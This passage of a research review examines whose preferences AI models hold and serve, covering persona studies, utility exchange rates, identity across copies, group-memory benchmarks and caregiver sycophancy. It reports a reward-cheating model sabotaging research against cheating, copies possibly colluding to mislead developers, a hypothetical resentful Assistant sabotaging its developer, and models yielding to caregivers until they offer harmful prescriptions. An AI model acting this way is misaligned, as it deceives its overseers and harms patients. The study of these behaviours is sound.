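The weights w define a direction in the model's internal activity, and the model should prefer tasks whose activity lies further along it. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The direction also affects Gemma's choices. When the researchers pushed the activity for one task along w and the activity for the other task the opposite way, they could move the chance of the first being chosen from about 1% to about 99%. Pushing along random directions had no effect.

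They found w using the models' ordinary assistant character, then instructed the models to play other characters. An evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If w represented only the assistant's preferences, it should have predicted the evil character's choices no better than that. Instead, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with those choices. This correlation is weak, explaining about 6% of the variation, but it has the opposite sign. For every other character too, w predicted choices better than the assistant's preferences did. Pushing along w also changed what each character chose.

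The direction therefore seems to represent something like "good by the standards of the character I am playing". In the notation u(w, i) for how well a world suits an individual, the model reuses part of its computation of u while the prompt determines i. When an assistant says what it prefers, the preference belongs primarily to its current character. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of tastes common to every character, as one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing them all, but found no clear sign of one.

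However, w barely carried over between Qwen's assistant and a sadistic character created by further training rather than by instructions. Pushing along w also did not control Qwen's choices the way it controlled Gemma's. The paper suggests that smaller models may combine several characters' preferences in one shared representation, while larger ones keep them separate. All these preferences are about which task to do, and an evil character can pick harmful tasks without wanting anything for itself. The study therefore identifies who holds a preference, but not who it is meant to benefit.

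### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a character played by a machine would care about itself, and it fits both sets of experiments. To predict what people write, a language model has to model what they believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training turns it into an assistant by selecting and refining one of these characters, called the Assistant. Users then mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely determine what the system does.

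On this account, a model that has read Alice's "I want coffee" has learned that someone like Alice wants coffee for herself, but the model does not want coffee. Self-interest enters when the model builds the Assistant from self-interested characters. The Assistant then says "I", and using the word may bring concern for itself. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default result of current training and that the company would not know how to avoid it.

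Some of the evidence comes from how assistants describe themselves. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both models wrongly spoke as if they were human, but Sonnet 4.5 did not ask for sugar, and a model's mistaken description of itself as human shows little about what it wants.

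Marks and colleagues suggest that a human-like Assistant may regard itself as deserving moral consideration, whether or not it is conscious, because people usually regard themselves that way. If the Assistant also believed that people had mistreated it, the theory predicts that the model might portray it as resentful and have it sabotage its developer, though this is not an observed case.

Such a character could also get its goals from stories about machines, rather than from human self-interest. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous machines. An assistant that tried to avoid being switched off might likewise be copying HAL 9000 rather than the human wish to live. To tell these apart, a tester could look for desires that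 are common among people but rare in fictional machines, such as the desire to rest.

The post proposing this theory says it is unclear how complete the theory is. Something other than the Assistant might also pursue goals, such as the underlying model using the character as a mask. The post also warns that internal features a model keeps from its early training may simply be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look better than it is. The theory can also accommodate a lot of contrary evidence. An assistant that miscounts the letters in a word is hardly human-like, but the post attributes this to a model trying and failing to portray a competent character. That may be right, but it leaves fewer observations that could prove the theory wrong.

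### Valuing itself against people

Choices between outcomes come closer to testing goals than word pairings do. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the method that Gilg and colleagues later used for tasks. They repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, fitted utilities to the answers, and used those utilities to calculate exchange rates. For example, a model that is indifferent between one healthy year for Alice and two for Bob values Alice's years twice as highly.

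They found that larger models chose fairly consistently, and that some models valued themselves above some people. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life, above a middle-class American's. It also valued other AIs above certain people, which looks a little like the concern for "my own kind" in the forum essay.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody knows what a year of healthy life would be for GPT-4o. To make sense of the question, a model could answer as a human-like character would about its own life. That would be a kind of self-adoption, but a shallow one if the question itself caused it. Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that the format of such questions strongly affects what they measure. Their own results show that a different character could give very different utilities. The exchange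 rate therefore describes GPT-4o in its default role, answering questions of this form. The utilities alone don't show whether it would accept harm to a person to protect itself while doing a job.

### What "itself" means when there are copies

Alice has one body and one life, so it is clear whom her selfish wants would benefit. But a company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, stop any of them, or copy one halfway through and continue both copies. By Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to whoever produced the sentence, and in these cases several things could arguably count as having produced it.

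*Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* (Variengien, 2026) lists three things people mean by "an AI": the model's weights (the numbers set by training), one running instance with its tools, and a persona that several models share, such as Claude. Suppose the kitchen assistant did want coffee for itself, and Carol's flat has an assistant running on the same weights.

| What "I" refers to | Would Alice's assistant mind if Carol's got the last cup? | Would it mind if a new model with the same persona replaced it? |
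|---|---|---|
| This running instance | Yes | Yes |
| The weights | No | Yes |
| The persona | No | No |

All three versions of the want lead to the same behaviour while there is only one kitchen and no replacement.

*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a safety research example in which two AIs debate and a third judges. They are three different AIs if we count by what training rewards each one for. The two debaters are the same AI if we count by their similar instructions, and all three are the same if they share the weights they were fine-tuned from. Which sense we use matters for whether they might collude. *The Pando Problem* argues that when people talk about an AI preserving its goals, they borrow a human idea of the individual.

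Models could also differ in what they want. According to *The Artificial Self*, models generally prefer a coherent identity, but different models lean towards different ones. The paper adds that an AI which people can copy, edit or simulate without its knowledge faces different strategic choices from a person with the same goals. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, Gorbachev writes that it is far from clear what self an AI agent would try to preserve, and that there have been few experiments.

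The self-preference study does not resolve this, because "You are ChatGPT" is true of the instance, the weights and the persona. Kingo is more informative because it had no weights, so a preference for it must have been for the character or for the conversation in which the researchers described it.

### Reward for this copy or for all of them

The ambiguity matters most for models that learn to want reward. Developers train assistants in episodes, which are scored attempts at a task. A model that came to value high scores for their own sake might want "that I get reward in this episode", or it might want every copy of itself to get reward. The wider goal still refers to the model, but copies that share it want the same outcomes. They might therefore work together to mislead their developers, whereas copies that care only about their own episode have no reason to protect one another.

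Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, disputes two arguments for expecting the narrow, indexical goal. One starts from personas. Characters in human text mostly want things for one individual in one situation, so a model that selects such a character might seek reward only for its current run. Meinke replies that early training could just as well favour goals about something in the real world. In a study of models that learned to cheat for reward, one model tried to sabotage research against such cheating so that future instances of itself could get reward easily. Meinke calls this mild evidence that the goal was at least partly non-indexical. The evidence can only be mild because the researchers had set out to produce a cheating model. Ordinary writing about AI also supports a non-indexical goal, because people speak of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" as one thing rather than as many separate runs.

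The other argument is about training several agents together. Suppose each of two copies of a model can report the other for cheating. The reporter gains 1 point and the other copy loses 3. A copy whose goal is to maximize only its own reward will report. A copy whose goal is to maximize their combined reward will stay silent, because reporting lowers the total by 2 points. If developers train each copy on its own score, they reinforce reporting and strengthen the goal of maximizing only its own reward.

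*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that Kimi, a Chinese model, favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning in which it played against a copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, as with Regan's two fathers, the selfish choice ("defecting") is better for each player, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes, so it treats its copy's choice as fixed and defects if it cares only about its own points. The result shows that training against a copy can change how a model reasons about copies, but it does not show a change in whom the model wants to benefit. An agent that follows causal decision theory could still care about both players' points, and would then often cooperate.

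Meinke finds the multi-agent argument plausible, but thinks another kind of training pushes the opposite way. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), so on a long job it may hand parts of the work to copies of itself, or write a summary when the window fills up and continue from that. Either way, it does better if it treats the other instances' success as its own. Meinke expects that companies currently train models this way much more than they train copies against one another.

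The two pressures differ mainly in how developers assign the score. If helping another copy lowers a model's score on its own part of a project by 1 point and raises the other copy's score by 3, scoring each part separately discourages help, while scoring the project as a whole encourages it. Even with a whole-project score, training rewards help only within the project. A model could earn that reward by aiming for the project's success, without any concern for copies elsewhere or for itself.

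Observed behaviour has not settled the matter. Some people who read the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, thought it was just seeking reward on the episode. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, however, "we can't tell what it is". When nothing a model does in one episode affects another, both goals lead to the same actions, much as "Alice" and "whoever is acting" did while Alice was alone in the kitchen. Schoen, also of Apollo Research, adds that o3 was almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, while newer models presumably are. The behaviour of o3 is therefore poor evidence about the effects of training alongside other agents.

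According to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, many misaligned AIs would probably either clearly care about themselves or be quite unsure what they value on reflection, which makes it harder to predict whether other AIs would share their goals.

A more telling experiment would make the two goals conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a model contrasting beliefs to measure whether it seeks reward. Researchers could adapt this method by training one version of a model to believe that an action raises its own score and lowers the scores of later copies, and another version to believe the reverse. A model that sought reward only for the current episode would take the action in the first case and avoid it in the second. A model that sought reward for all its copies would do the opposite, if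 there were enough later copies to outweigh its own score.

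## Do assistants keep apart the preferences of several people?

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol plan a dinner in a group chat that includes an assistant. Bob writes, "Alice hates mushrooms." Every message shows who wrote it, which is information that developers usually leave out when they pool comparisons to train a reward model. Even with this information, the assistant can lose track of whose preference Bob reported.

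An assistant makes an error of attribution when it assigns a person-bound preference to the wrong person, for example by concluding that Bob hates mushrooms. It makes an error of aggregation when it presents one member's wish as the group's, for example by telling the restaurant that nobody in the party eats mushrooms. This second error produces something close to the personless reading. The experiments on both kinds of error test assistants and the memory systems attached to them, not reward models.

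### How an assistant files what people say

A group chat can run to tens of thousands of messages, too many for a model to reread whenever someone asks a question. Developers therefore add a memory system that stores messages as they arrive, either word for word or as short notes written by a language model. When someone asks a question, the system finds the entries that best match it and adds them to the model's input. If the right entry is missing, the model has to guess or decline to answer.

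Developers designed most of these systems for one user talking to one assistant. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes two design choices that cause problems in groups. One is to use the sender's name only to select a memory store, so a message from Bob goes into Bob's store even if it is about Alice. If the system shortens "Alice hates mushrooms" to "hates mushrooms", the note becomes a false statement about Bob. When Alice later asks for a recipe, the system searches her store, finds nothing about mushrooms, and may suggest a mushroom risotto.

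The other choice is to let a new statement overwrite an older, conflicting one. This works when Alice changes her mind. But if the group shares one store and Carol writes that she loves mushrooms, her statement can erase Alice's.

### Questions whose answer depends on who asks

To test memory systems on groups, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 120,000 workplace chat messages, split equally among technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. A program chose which character would write next and in which thread, and GPT-5 wrote the message in that character's style. About a quarter of the replies disagree with an earlier point, and the characters sometimes reverse their decisions.

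Each question comes from one member of the chat, and the right answer can depend on who that is. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs computer systems. Other questions use "I", so the system has to look for information about the person asking. The table compares a keyword search of the original messages with two memory systems that write notes. GPT-5 wrote the final answers for all three.

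| What the question requires | Keyword search | Hindsight | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining distant messages | 40% | 42% | 22% |
| Keeping up with changed decisions | 25% | 18% | 5% |
| Interpreting a term as the asker uses it | 14% | 38% | 11% |
| Working out what "I" implies | 41% | 41% | 20% |
| Reasoning about dates | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| Declining when the chat has no answer | 78% | 77% | 83% |
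| Average | 43% | 46% | 26% |

The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a search-based system had failed to answer, so comparisons between systems are more informative. Hindsight had the highest average, but keyword search beat the other four memory systems. On questions with "I", the best memory system scored 47%, the same as a plain search that matches messages by meaning. Judging from the percentages, there were only 49 of these questions, so the gap between 47% and 41% is three answers.

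Most errors occurred because the retrieved entries lacked the message GPT-5 needed. Excluding questions that the chat didn't answer, this message was missing for 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system. For another 7% to 24%, the message was retrieved but GPT-5 still answered wrongly.

In one question, a compliance officer asks which teams "I" need to agree on some formatting rules. Earlier in the chat, he had named Finance and Data Engineering. Keyword search led to the right answer because it found his message, and so did Hindsight, because its note recorded his name, his request and both teams. Mem0's notes kept only the topic of each message, and GPT-5 guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". A system called A-Mem retrieved three messages by a data analyst who had written more about the subject, and GPT-5 gave no answer.

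With three other systems, GPT-5 named both correct teams but added teams that colleagues had mentioned. This is close to an aggregation error, because the answer combines several people's requests into one the officer never made.

The benchmark mainly covers work facts and decisions rather than personal tastes. Its update questions are about decisions that changed, so they do not directly test whether a system can preserve two members' conflicting wishes.

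### Recording who spoke and whom it concerns

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerMem-R1*, propose giving each note two separate fields. The source is the person who provided the information, and the owner is the person or group it concerns. Three messages from Bob would produce these notes:

| Bob's message | Source | Owner | Kind of note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice hates mushrooms" | Bob | Alice | One member's report about another |
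| "I'd rather have Thai food" | Bob | Bob | A personal preference |
| "Then it's settled, we're having Thai" | Bob | The group | A group decision |

When Carol asks what she can cook for Alice, the system looks up the notes that Alice owns and finds the one about mushrooms. Because that note's source is Bob, the model can treat it as second-hand. If Alice then writes that she only dislikes tinned mushrooms, the system adds a note with Alice as both source and owner, and keeps Bob's. It also stores every message word for word and links each note to the messages it came from.

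Two fields, one for the source of a preference and one for its owner, are not always enough. If Carol writes, "Bob said Alice hates mushrooms," the source is Carol and the owner is Alice, so only the sentence itself records Bob's role. When Alice says she wants her mother to have the aisle seat, the owner could be Alice, who holds the preference, or her mother, who benefits from it.

Under the rule for group decisions, the note-writing model is supposed to treat phrases such as "then it is settled" as signs of a group decision, even when one person announces it. If Bob writes "then it is settled" before anyone else has replied, the system could record his wish as the group's.

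With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench and keyword search scored 44.6%. With GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search scored 46.2% and SpeakerMem-R1 42.7%. Even when GPT-5.6-luna was used for every step, Mem0 scored 20% and A-Mem 27%. It is therefore unlikely that the other memory systems did badly only because Yang and colleagues had used an old, small model to write the systems' notes.

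SpeakerMem-R1 had a larger advantage on SocialMemBench, which has 1,031 questions about chats in social groups. It scored 69.2% with DeepSeek, against 56.8% for A-Mem, the best of the other systems. But these chats are short enough for a model to read in full, and DeepSeek scored 69.4% that way without a memory system.

Zheng and colleagues did not test the system without the source and owner fields, so nobody knows how much the fields contribute. Removing all the notes and keeping only the original messages lowered the SocialMemBench score from 69.2% to 54.8%, but this also removed the group records and the histories of changed plans. The scores by question type are more informative.

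| SocialMemBench question | SpeakerMem-R1 | SpeakerMem-R1 with an extra search | A-Mem | Whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who said something | 90% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| What one member believes about another | 78% | 79% | 65% | 77% |
| What the group decided or expects | 69% | 70% | 77% | 52% |
| Group norms and individual exceptions | 46% | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| Where each member stands | 9% | 5% | 9% | 18% |

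SpeakerMem-R1 did well on the two types of question about attribution, which is consistent with the fields helping. It had no clear advantage on questions about the group, although it keeps separate records for individuals and groups. Every method did badly on questions about each member's position. Judging by the percentages, there were only 22 such questions, and leaving out one member can make an answer wrong.

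Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model to write the notes, using a reward that depends partly on whose notes they are. The formula compares the model's notes with reference notes separately for each owner p. A note counts as a match only if its source and owner are both right. Each owner's score is

F_p = 2 × (matches) ÷ (notes written + reference notes)

The memory's score is then 0.8 times the average F_p plus 0.2 times the lowest F_p. Suppose the reference memory has one note saying that Alice hates mushrooms and one saying that Bob likes olives. If the model files both under Bob, Alice's score is 0 and Bob's is 2 × 1 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The memory would score 1 if both notes were under the right names, but it scores 0.27 because of the misfiled note, an error that an ordinary comparison of the text alone would not detect.

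Training with this reward raised accuracy from 57.4% to 68.2% on 305 SocialMemBench questions. The full reward also depended on valid formatting and on whether the notes helped answer questions, so the name check may not explain all of the improvement. The formula is also not a learned reward model, because it needs reference notes that already have the right names.

### When other people's preferences are within reach

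If everyone's memories are kept completely separate, an assistant can't use what it learned about a booking site for Alice to help Bob. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each serve one user but share part of their memory. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures and keeps preferences private. For example, a shared procedure for ordering drinks might include the step "check what temperature the user likes". Each agent then finds the answer, such as "extra ice", in its own user's memory, so the same procedure can work for everyone.

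Sharing procedures helped somewhat. On VitaBench 2.0, a set of delivery, in-store and travel tasks, it raised the average success rate of four models by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points over agents that had only their own user's memories. On website tasks, it raised the success rate for individual steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points when users' own memories had nothing about the site. The benefit disappeared when those memories almost always covered the site already. Sharing also spread bad procedures. Building the memories from agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations lowered ShareMem's success rate by 5.9 points.

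Hu and colleagues then let agents also retrieve other users' preferences. They labelled each preference with its owner and told the agents that only the current user's preferences had authority. They also reserved at least seven of the ten places in each search result for the current user's preferences, if that user had enough entries. Average scores were still below ShareMem's for all four models, on both the service tasks and a coding benchmark. Without the reserved places, an average of fewer than two of the ten retrieved preferences belonged to the current user, and scores fell further.

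In one failed task, a user asked for a particular milk tea. The memory stored for that user specified extra ice, but another user had ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered it hot and attributed the choice to the user it was serving. In another failed task, an agent bought a business-class ticket to Seoul for a user who should have had economy, because a different user preferred business class.

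A language model checked the failed tasks in which agents had retrieved other people's preferences. It confirmed this kind of misuse in 3.5% of failures on service tasks and 3.4% of failures on coding tasks, though for one model, Gemma 4, it was 10.7% of coding failures. The check may have missed some cases.

Misuse may not be the only cause of the lower scores. For Qwen 3.6 on the service tasks, the 38 confirmed cases were 1.6% of all attempts, but its success rate was 3.2 points below ShareMem's. Other people's preferences may also lower the scores by taking places in the search results that the user's own preferences could have filled.

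### Remembering a wish and acting on it

A group assistant cannot keep members' preferences private from one another, because it often has to write one reply for all of them. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ShareMem's, tested this with GroupAssistBench, a set of 2,395 questions and requests based on 50 real Chinese group chats whose members used an assistant.

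In one chat, nine people plan a trip. They agree to leave on 1 May, then move the departure to 30 April at an extra cost of 50 yuan each. One of them wants a window seat. A member later asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. A good reply gives the new date, counts all nine travellers and says that one of them wants a window seat. Telling everyone to book window seats would wrongly treat one person's preference as the whole group's.

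The benchmark scores recall by the share of required facts that an answer includes. It scores requests like the reminder against a list of criteria and takes off points for faults such as using the old date. Hu and colleagues based these penalties on 97 real complaints, including 23 about the assistant misreading a member's current situation. In the table, GPT-5.6-terra writes the replies using the whole chat, keyword search results or a memory system called EverMemOS.

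| What the model receives | Recall, one fact | Recall, conflicting facts | Use, one fact | Use, conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chat | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Keyword search results | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| EverMemOS | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

When facts conflicted, EverMemOS recalled more of them than the model did with the whole chat, but replies based on EverMemOS were worse. Longer answers may also explain part of its advantage in recall. On a measure that penalizes extra facts, the model scored 0.36 with the whole chat, while EverMemOS scored 0.30.

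Recall and use are scored differently, so a lower score on use alone does not show that an assistant failed to use what it remembered. Hu and colleagues therefore found 497 facts that one question asked for directly and that another request in the same group required the assistant to use. The model recalled the fact but failed to use it in 21% to 27% of cases with the six memory systems, compared with 11% to 16% for models that read the whole chat.

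About a third of the facts that went unused with memory systems never reached the model, often because the request did not mention them. For example, a search for wording similar to a request for a ticket reminder can miss a preference for window seats. The rest were in the model's input, but the model did not use them in its reply. Hu and colleagues added a step that identifies whom each fact concerns, how widely it applies and whether it is still current. This raised the average use score of three memory systems by 0.02 to 0.04, still far below the model's average of 0.43 when it was given the whole chat.

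The benchmark counts a disagreement between members as a conflict only if the chat later settled it, so every conflict has a current answer. If Alice wants Thai food, Bob wants pizza and neither gives way, the group has no shared preference to report. A good reply would say who wants what, and perhaps suggest a place that serves both. An assistant that has learned to treat the latest statement as the current plan would order pizza if Bob wrote last.

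## Do assistants notice when a request is for someone else?

Alice asks her assistant in a private chat what to buy her father for his birthday. The assistant has a note that she loves strong coffee. Alice is the only user in the chat, so the assistant can't confuse her with another group member, but it may still suggest an espresso machine because she would enjoy one. Her father is the beneficiary, so the present should suit his tastes.

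An assistant can also go wrong when the user says outright what she wants for the other person. If Alice wants her father to stop taking a medicine that he needs, an assistant that does what she prefers will harm him. Researchers have tested assistants on both kinds of mistake, and automatic judges on the misuse of stored preferences. None of these tests included a trained reward model.

### Stored tastes and other people

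Hundreds of notes about Alice may help an assistant plan her own dinner but mislead it when she asks about her father's. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 "baiting" questions, which resemble something in the user's stored history but do not call for it. In one, a software engineer asks what to do with a six-year-old nephew who is visiting for the weekend. An assistant that proposes a coding workshop has planned the visit around the engineer rather than the nephew. In another, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.

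Hu and colleagues call this mistake subject confusion. Their scores combine it with three other patterns, such as bringing up the user's love of running when the user asks how to relax during a conference break. A score of 100 means the answers contained no unnecessary personal references.

| Model | No memory | Simple search of past conversations | Three more elaborate memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
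| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 59 | 37 to 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 40 | 22 to 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98 | 62 | 24 to 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 59 | 27 to 37 |

The scores without memory are high because those models had nothing to misapply. The low scores exaggerate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, since human reviewers kept only questions whose answers memory had made worse. But the low scores show that searching for related notes is not enough. The notes that one memory system retrieved for baiting questions had an average similarity of about 80% to the question. A note about the engineer's hobbies is similar to a question about fun things to do, and the similarity score doesn't reflect who will be doing them.

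Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a request and one stored preference, and asked whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the instructions told the models to consider whether the preference applied. These figures cover every kind of inapplicable preference, including a taste for strongly rhythmic music when the user wants help falling asleep. In one example that does involve another recipient, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and words from the user's stored preferences, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable and pushed the answer towards a party.

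Feng and colleagues propose a method that works backwards from the user's wording. For each possible way of using a preference, a model predicts the request the user would have written and compares it with the real one. If Alice had wanted a present that she and her father could both use, she would probably have mentioned it, so her silence is evidence that her own tastes don't matter. The method also takes into account how plausible each intention is, given the available information about the user. In a test with several stored preferences at once, it raised the share that the assistant handled correctly from 40% to 52%.

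Newer models seem better at leaving personal details out, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built histories for 200 simulated users from real social media activity. On general questions that needed no personalisation, GPT-5.5 scored 85% when it read the whole history and 75% when it used the memory system Mem0. Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the history itself, scored 87%. When the user had ruled out a topic, or the situation made a personal reference awkward, scores ranged from 60% to 83%. These tests measure scope, meaning whether a model applies a preference outside the situations it was meant for. The benchmark also covers how answers treat friends, groups and recipients, but only as one part of a broader score.

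### Can an automatic judge spot the mistake?

Developers often use language models to judge answers and may train assistants on those judgments. If the judge rates the espresso machine highly because it seems thoughtful, training will encourage similar suggestions. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 403 scenarios, each with one suitable answer and one containing a deliberate mistake. The judge saw the conversation and a single answer, and had to decide whether the answer used the user's history properly, too little or too much.

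One kind of mistake is scope leakage, where an assistant takes a preference the user holds in one role and applies it when the same user is acting in another. For example, a woman who rents out a holiday home never refunds bookings for holiday periods. Later she plans a family dinner and asks whether to check the restaurant's cancellation policy. The faulty answer brings in her own strict policy as a host, though she is asking as a customer.

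Liu and colleagues also include cases in which a preference was "held for a different person or object". They report these together with scenarios about scope and time, so there is no separate figure for cases involving a different person.

| Judge | Scope leakage caught | Mistakes caught in scenarios about person, scope or time | Suitable answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 71% | 73% | 25% |
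| GLM-5 | 64% | 70% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 68% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 33% | 3% |

Replacing the model judges with people might not help much. In a sample of 40 answers that overused the user's history, two human annotators caught 63% and 50%, while Kimi caught 70%. But the annotators faulted far fewer suitable answers. They also caught 94% of the answers that neglected a relevant preference, while the best model judge in the comparison caught 64%. People may mind an unnecessary personal reference less than a neglected preference.

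Judges did much better when they saw both answers side by side, picking the suitable one 89% of the time. When they rated each answer separately, the suitable one scored higher in only 63% of pairs, and 36% were ties. This is encouraging for reward models that learn from a judge's comparisons, but it helps only if one of the two answers is right. If both draft replies suggest coffee equipment for Alice's father, the judge will pick the better coffee suggestion even though neither is suitable. The ready-made reward model that favoured answers using memories whenever it could see those memories might make this problem worse.

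### When a caregiver wants the wrong treatment

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied users who state a preference about someone else's treatment. Their benchmark has 450 cases drawn from clinical guidelines and professional reference material, split equally between older adults, children and animals. Each case describes a patient and includes a question, a recommended course of action and an inferior one. In one case, the owner of a healthy budgie asks about the grit in its cage. The recommended action is to remove the grit, because some budgies eat enough to block the gut, and the inferior one is to keep providing it.

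The models played a doctor or vet. A second model played the caregiver, who either asked a neutral question or said they preferred the inferior option. The caregiver then replied to the advice for up to five rounds, and kept pressing for the inferior option if they had preferred it at the start. A third model judged each answer and stopped at the first one that would leave the patient at a meaningful medical disadvantage. The patient's medical facts stayed the same throughout.

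The first column of the table shows how often a model gave appropriate advice in reply to the neutral question. The other columns include only those cases and show how often the advice became inappropriate by the fifth round.

| Model | Appropriate first answer | Became inappropriate, no preference stated | Became inappropriate, inferior option preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 4% | 34% |
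| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 4% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 19% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74% | 41% | 75% |

Mishra and colleagues also tested Muse Spark 1.3 on the human patients. A preference for the inferior option raised its failure rate only from 5% to 11% for older adults and from 10% to 21% for children, so the effect is not always large.

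Most models at first resisted when the caregiver preferred the inferior option. Claude Sonnet 5's opening answer was inappropriate in 7% of these cases, but this rose to 42% after one more message from the caregiver. In one conversation, a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up milk. Claude explained that the medicine would not help and could raise the risk of infection. The parent replied that it was the only option they could realistically manage. Claude repeated its objections, then offered to write the prescription if the parent still wanted it.

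The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 pairs of conversations, each with one neutral conversation and one in which the caregiver preferred the inferior option. They found failures in 14 and 13 of the conversations with a preference, almost the same as the automatic judge's 14. But each also found failures in eight of the neutral conversations, where the judge found none. The increase was therefore 20 percentage points for one reviewer and 17 for the other, compared with 47 for the judge. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had chosen only neutral conversations that the judge considered appropriate. With so few pairs, the reviewers' results also cannot rule out an effect of zero.

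### The same wish from the patient

To test whether it matters who wants the inferior treatment, Mishra and colleagues wrote 112 of the cases about older adults in two versions, one where the patient asks about their own care and one where the patient's adult child asks. The older person receives the treatment in both, so the versions differ only in whether the user will bear the consequences. In each version, the user either states no preference or prefers the same inferior option.

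| User | Became inappropriate, no preference stated | Became inappropriate, inferior option preferred | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 14.5% | 45.3% | 30.8 points |
| Patient's adult child | 15.2% | 44.7% | 29.5 points |

Averaged over all seven models, the increase was 1.3 points smaller for caregivers than for patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.1 points smaller to 4.7 points larger. On average, the models yielded about equally to patients and to relatives who would not have to live with the treatment themselves.

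Individual models may differ. The increase was 25 points with patients and 35 with caregivers for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 29 and 12 for Kimi K2.5. The intervals for these differences only just reach zero. On a narrower measure, which counts only failures where the model recommended or allowed the option the user wanted, Kimi clearly yielded more to patients than to caregivers.

Yielding equally to patients and relatives is not automatically a mistake. A treatment that is wrong for the patient is wrong whoever asks for it, and Mishra and colleagues do not assume that the recommendation should change with the asker. But patients and relatives have different authority. A competent adult may turn down good treatment for herself. Under the American Medical Association guidance that the paper cites, a son deciding for her has to go by what she would want or, if nobody knows that, what is best for her.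 When models yield to patients, they might therefore sometimes be respecting the patients' choices, though clumsily. If so, yielding to the son just as often would give him the same freedom to decide for his mother that she has to decide for herself.

Most of the models' first answers suited the patient, so confusion about who the patient was does not fully explain the results. They fit better with deference to whoever is typing, as in experiments where models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe". In both versions the user holds the preference, and only the user's relation to the beneficiary changes. A useful further test would keep the son as the user and compare "I want her to stop the tablets" with "She wants to stop the tablets". A model that tracks who holds the preference should respond differently, perhaps by asking what his mother said and whether she understood the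 risks.

### How often models asked what the patient wanted

Mishra and colleagues used the same 112 cases to check whether models asked the caregiver about the patient's wishes or recommended finding them out. The models did so in 2.4% of the neutral conversations and 14.1% of those where the caregiver preferred the inferior option. They made some explicit reference to the patient's preferences, choices, consent or goals in 9.1% and 31.0% of these conversations, respectively.

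The check covered one answer per conversation, either the first inappropriate one or the fifth if none was inappropriate. It would have missed questions that models asked in earlier rounds, so the true rates are probably higher. Asking had no clear link with better advice. When the caregiver preferred the inferior option, models asked in 12.6% of the answers that failed and 17.5% of the final answers in conversations that never failed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

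For the children's cases, the researchers added an instruction that the patient is the primary beneficiary and that a warning does not make an inappropriate treatment appropriate. When the parent preferred the inferior option, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate fell from 65% to 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 37% to 35%, which could be chance, and Qwen 3 8B improved little. The instruction combined a reminder about the patient with advice on refusing requests, so it is unclear which part helped Claude.

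### When the user's wishes should count

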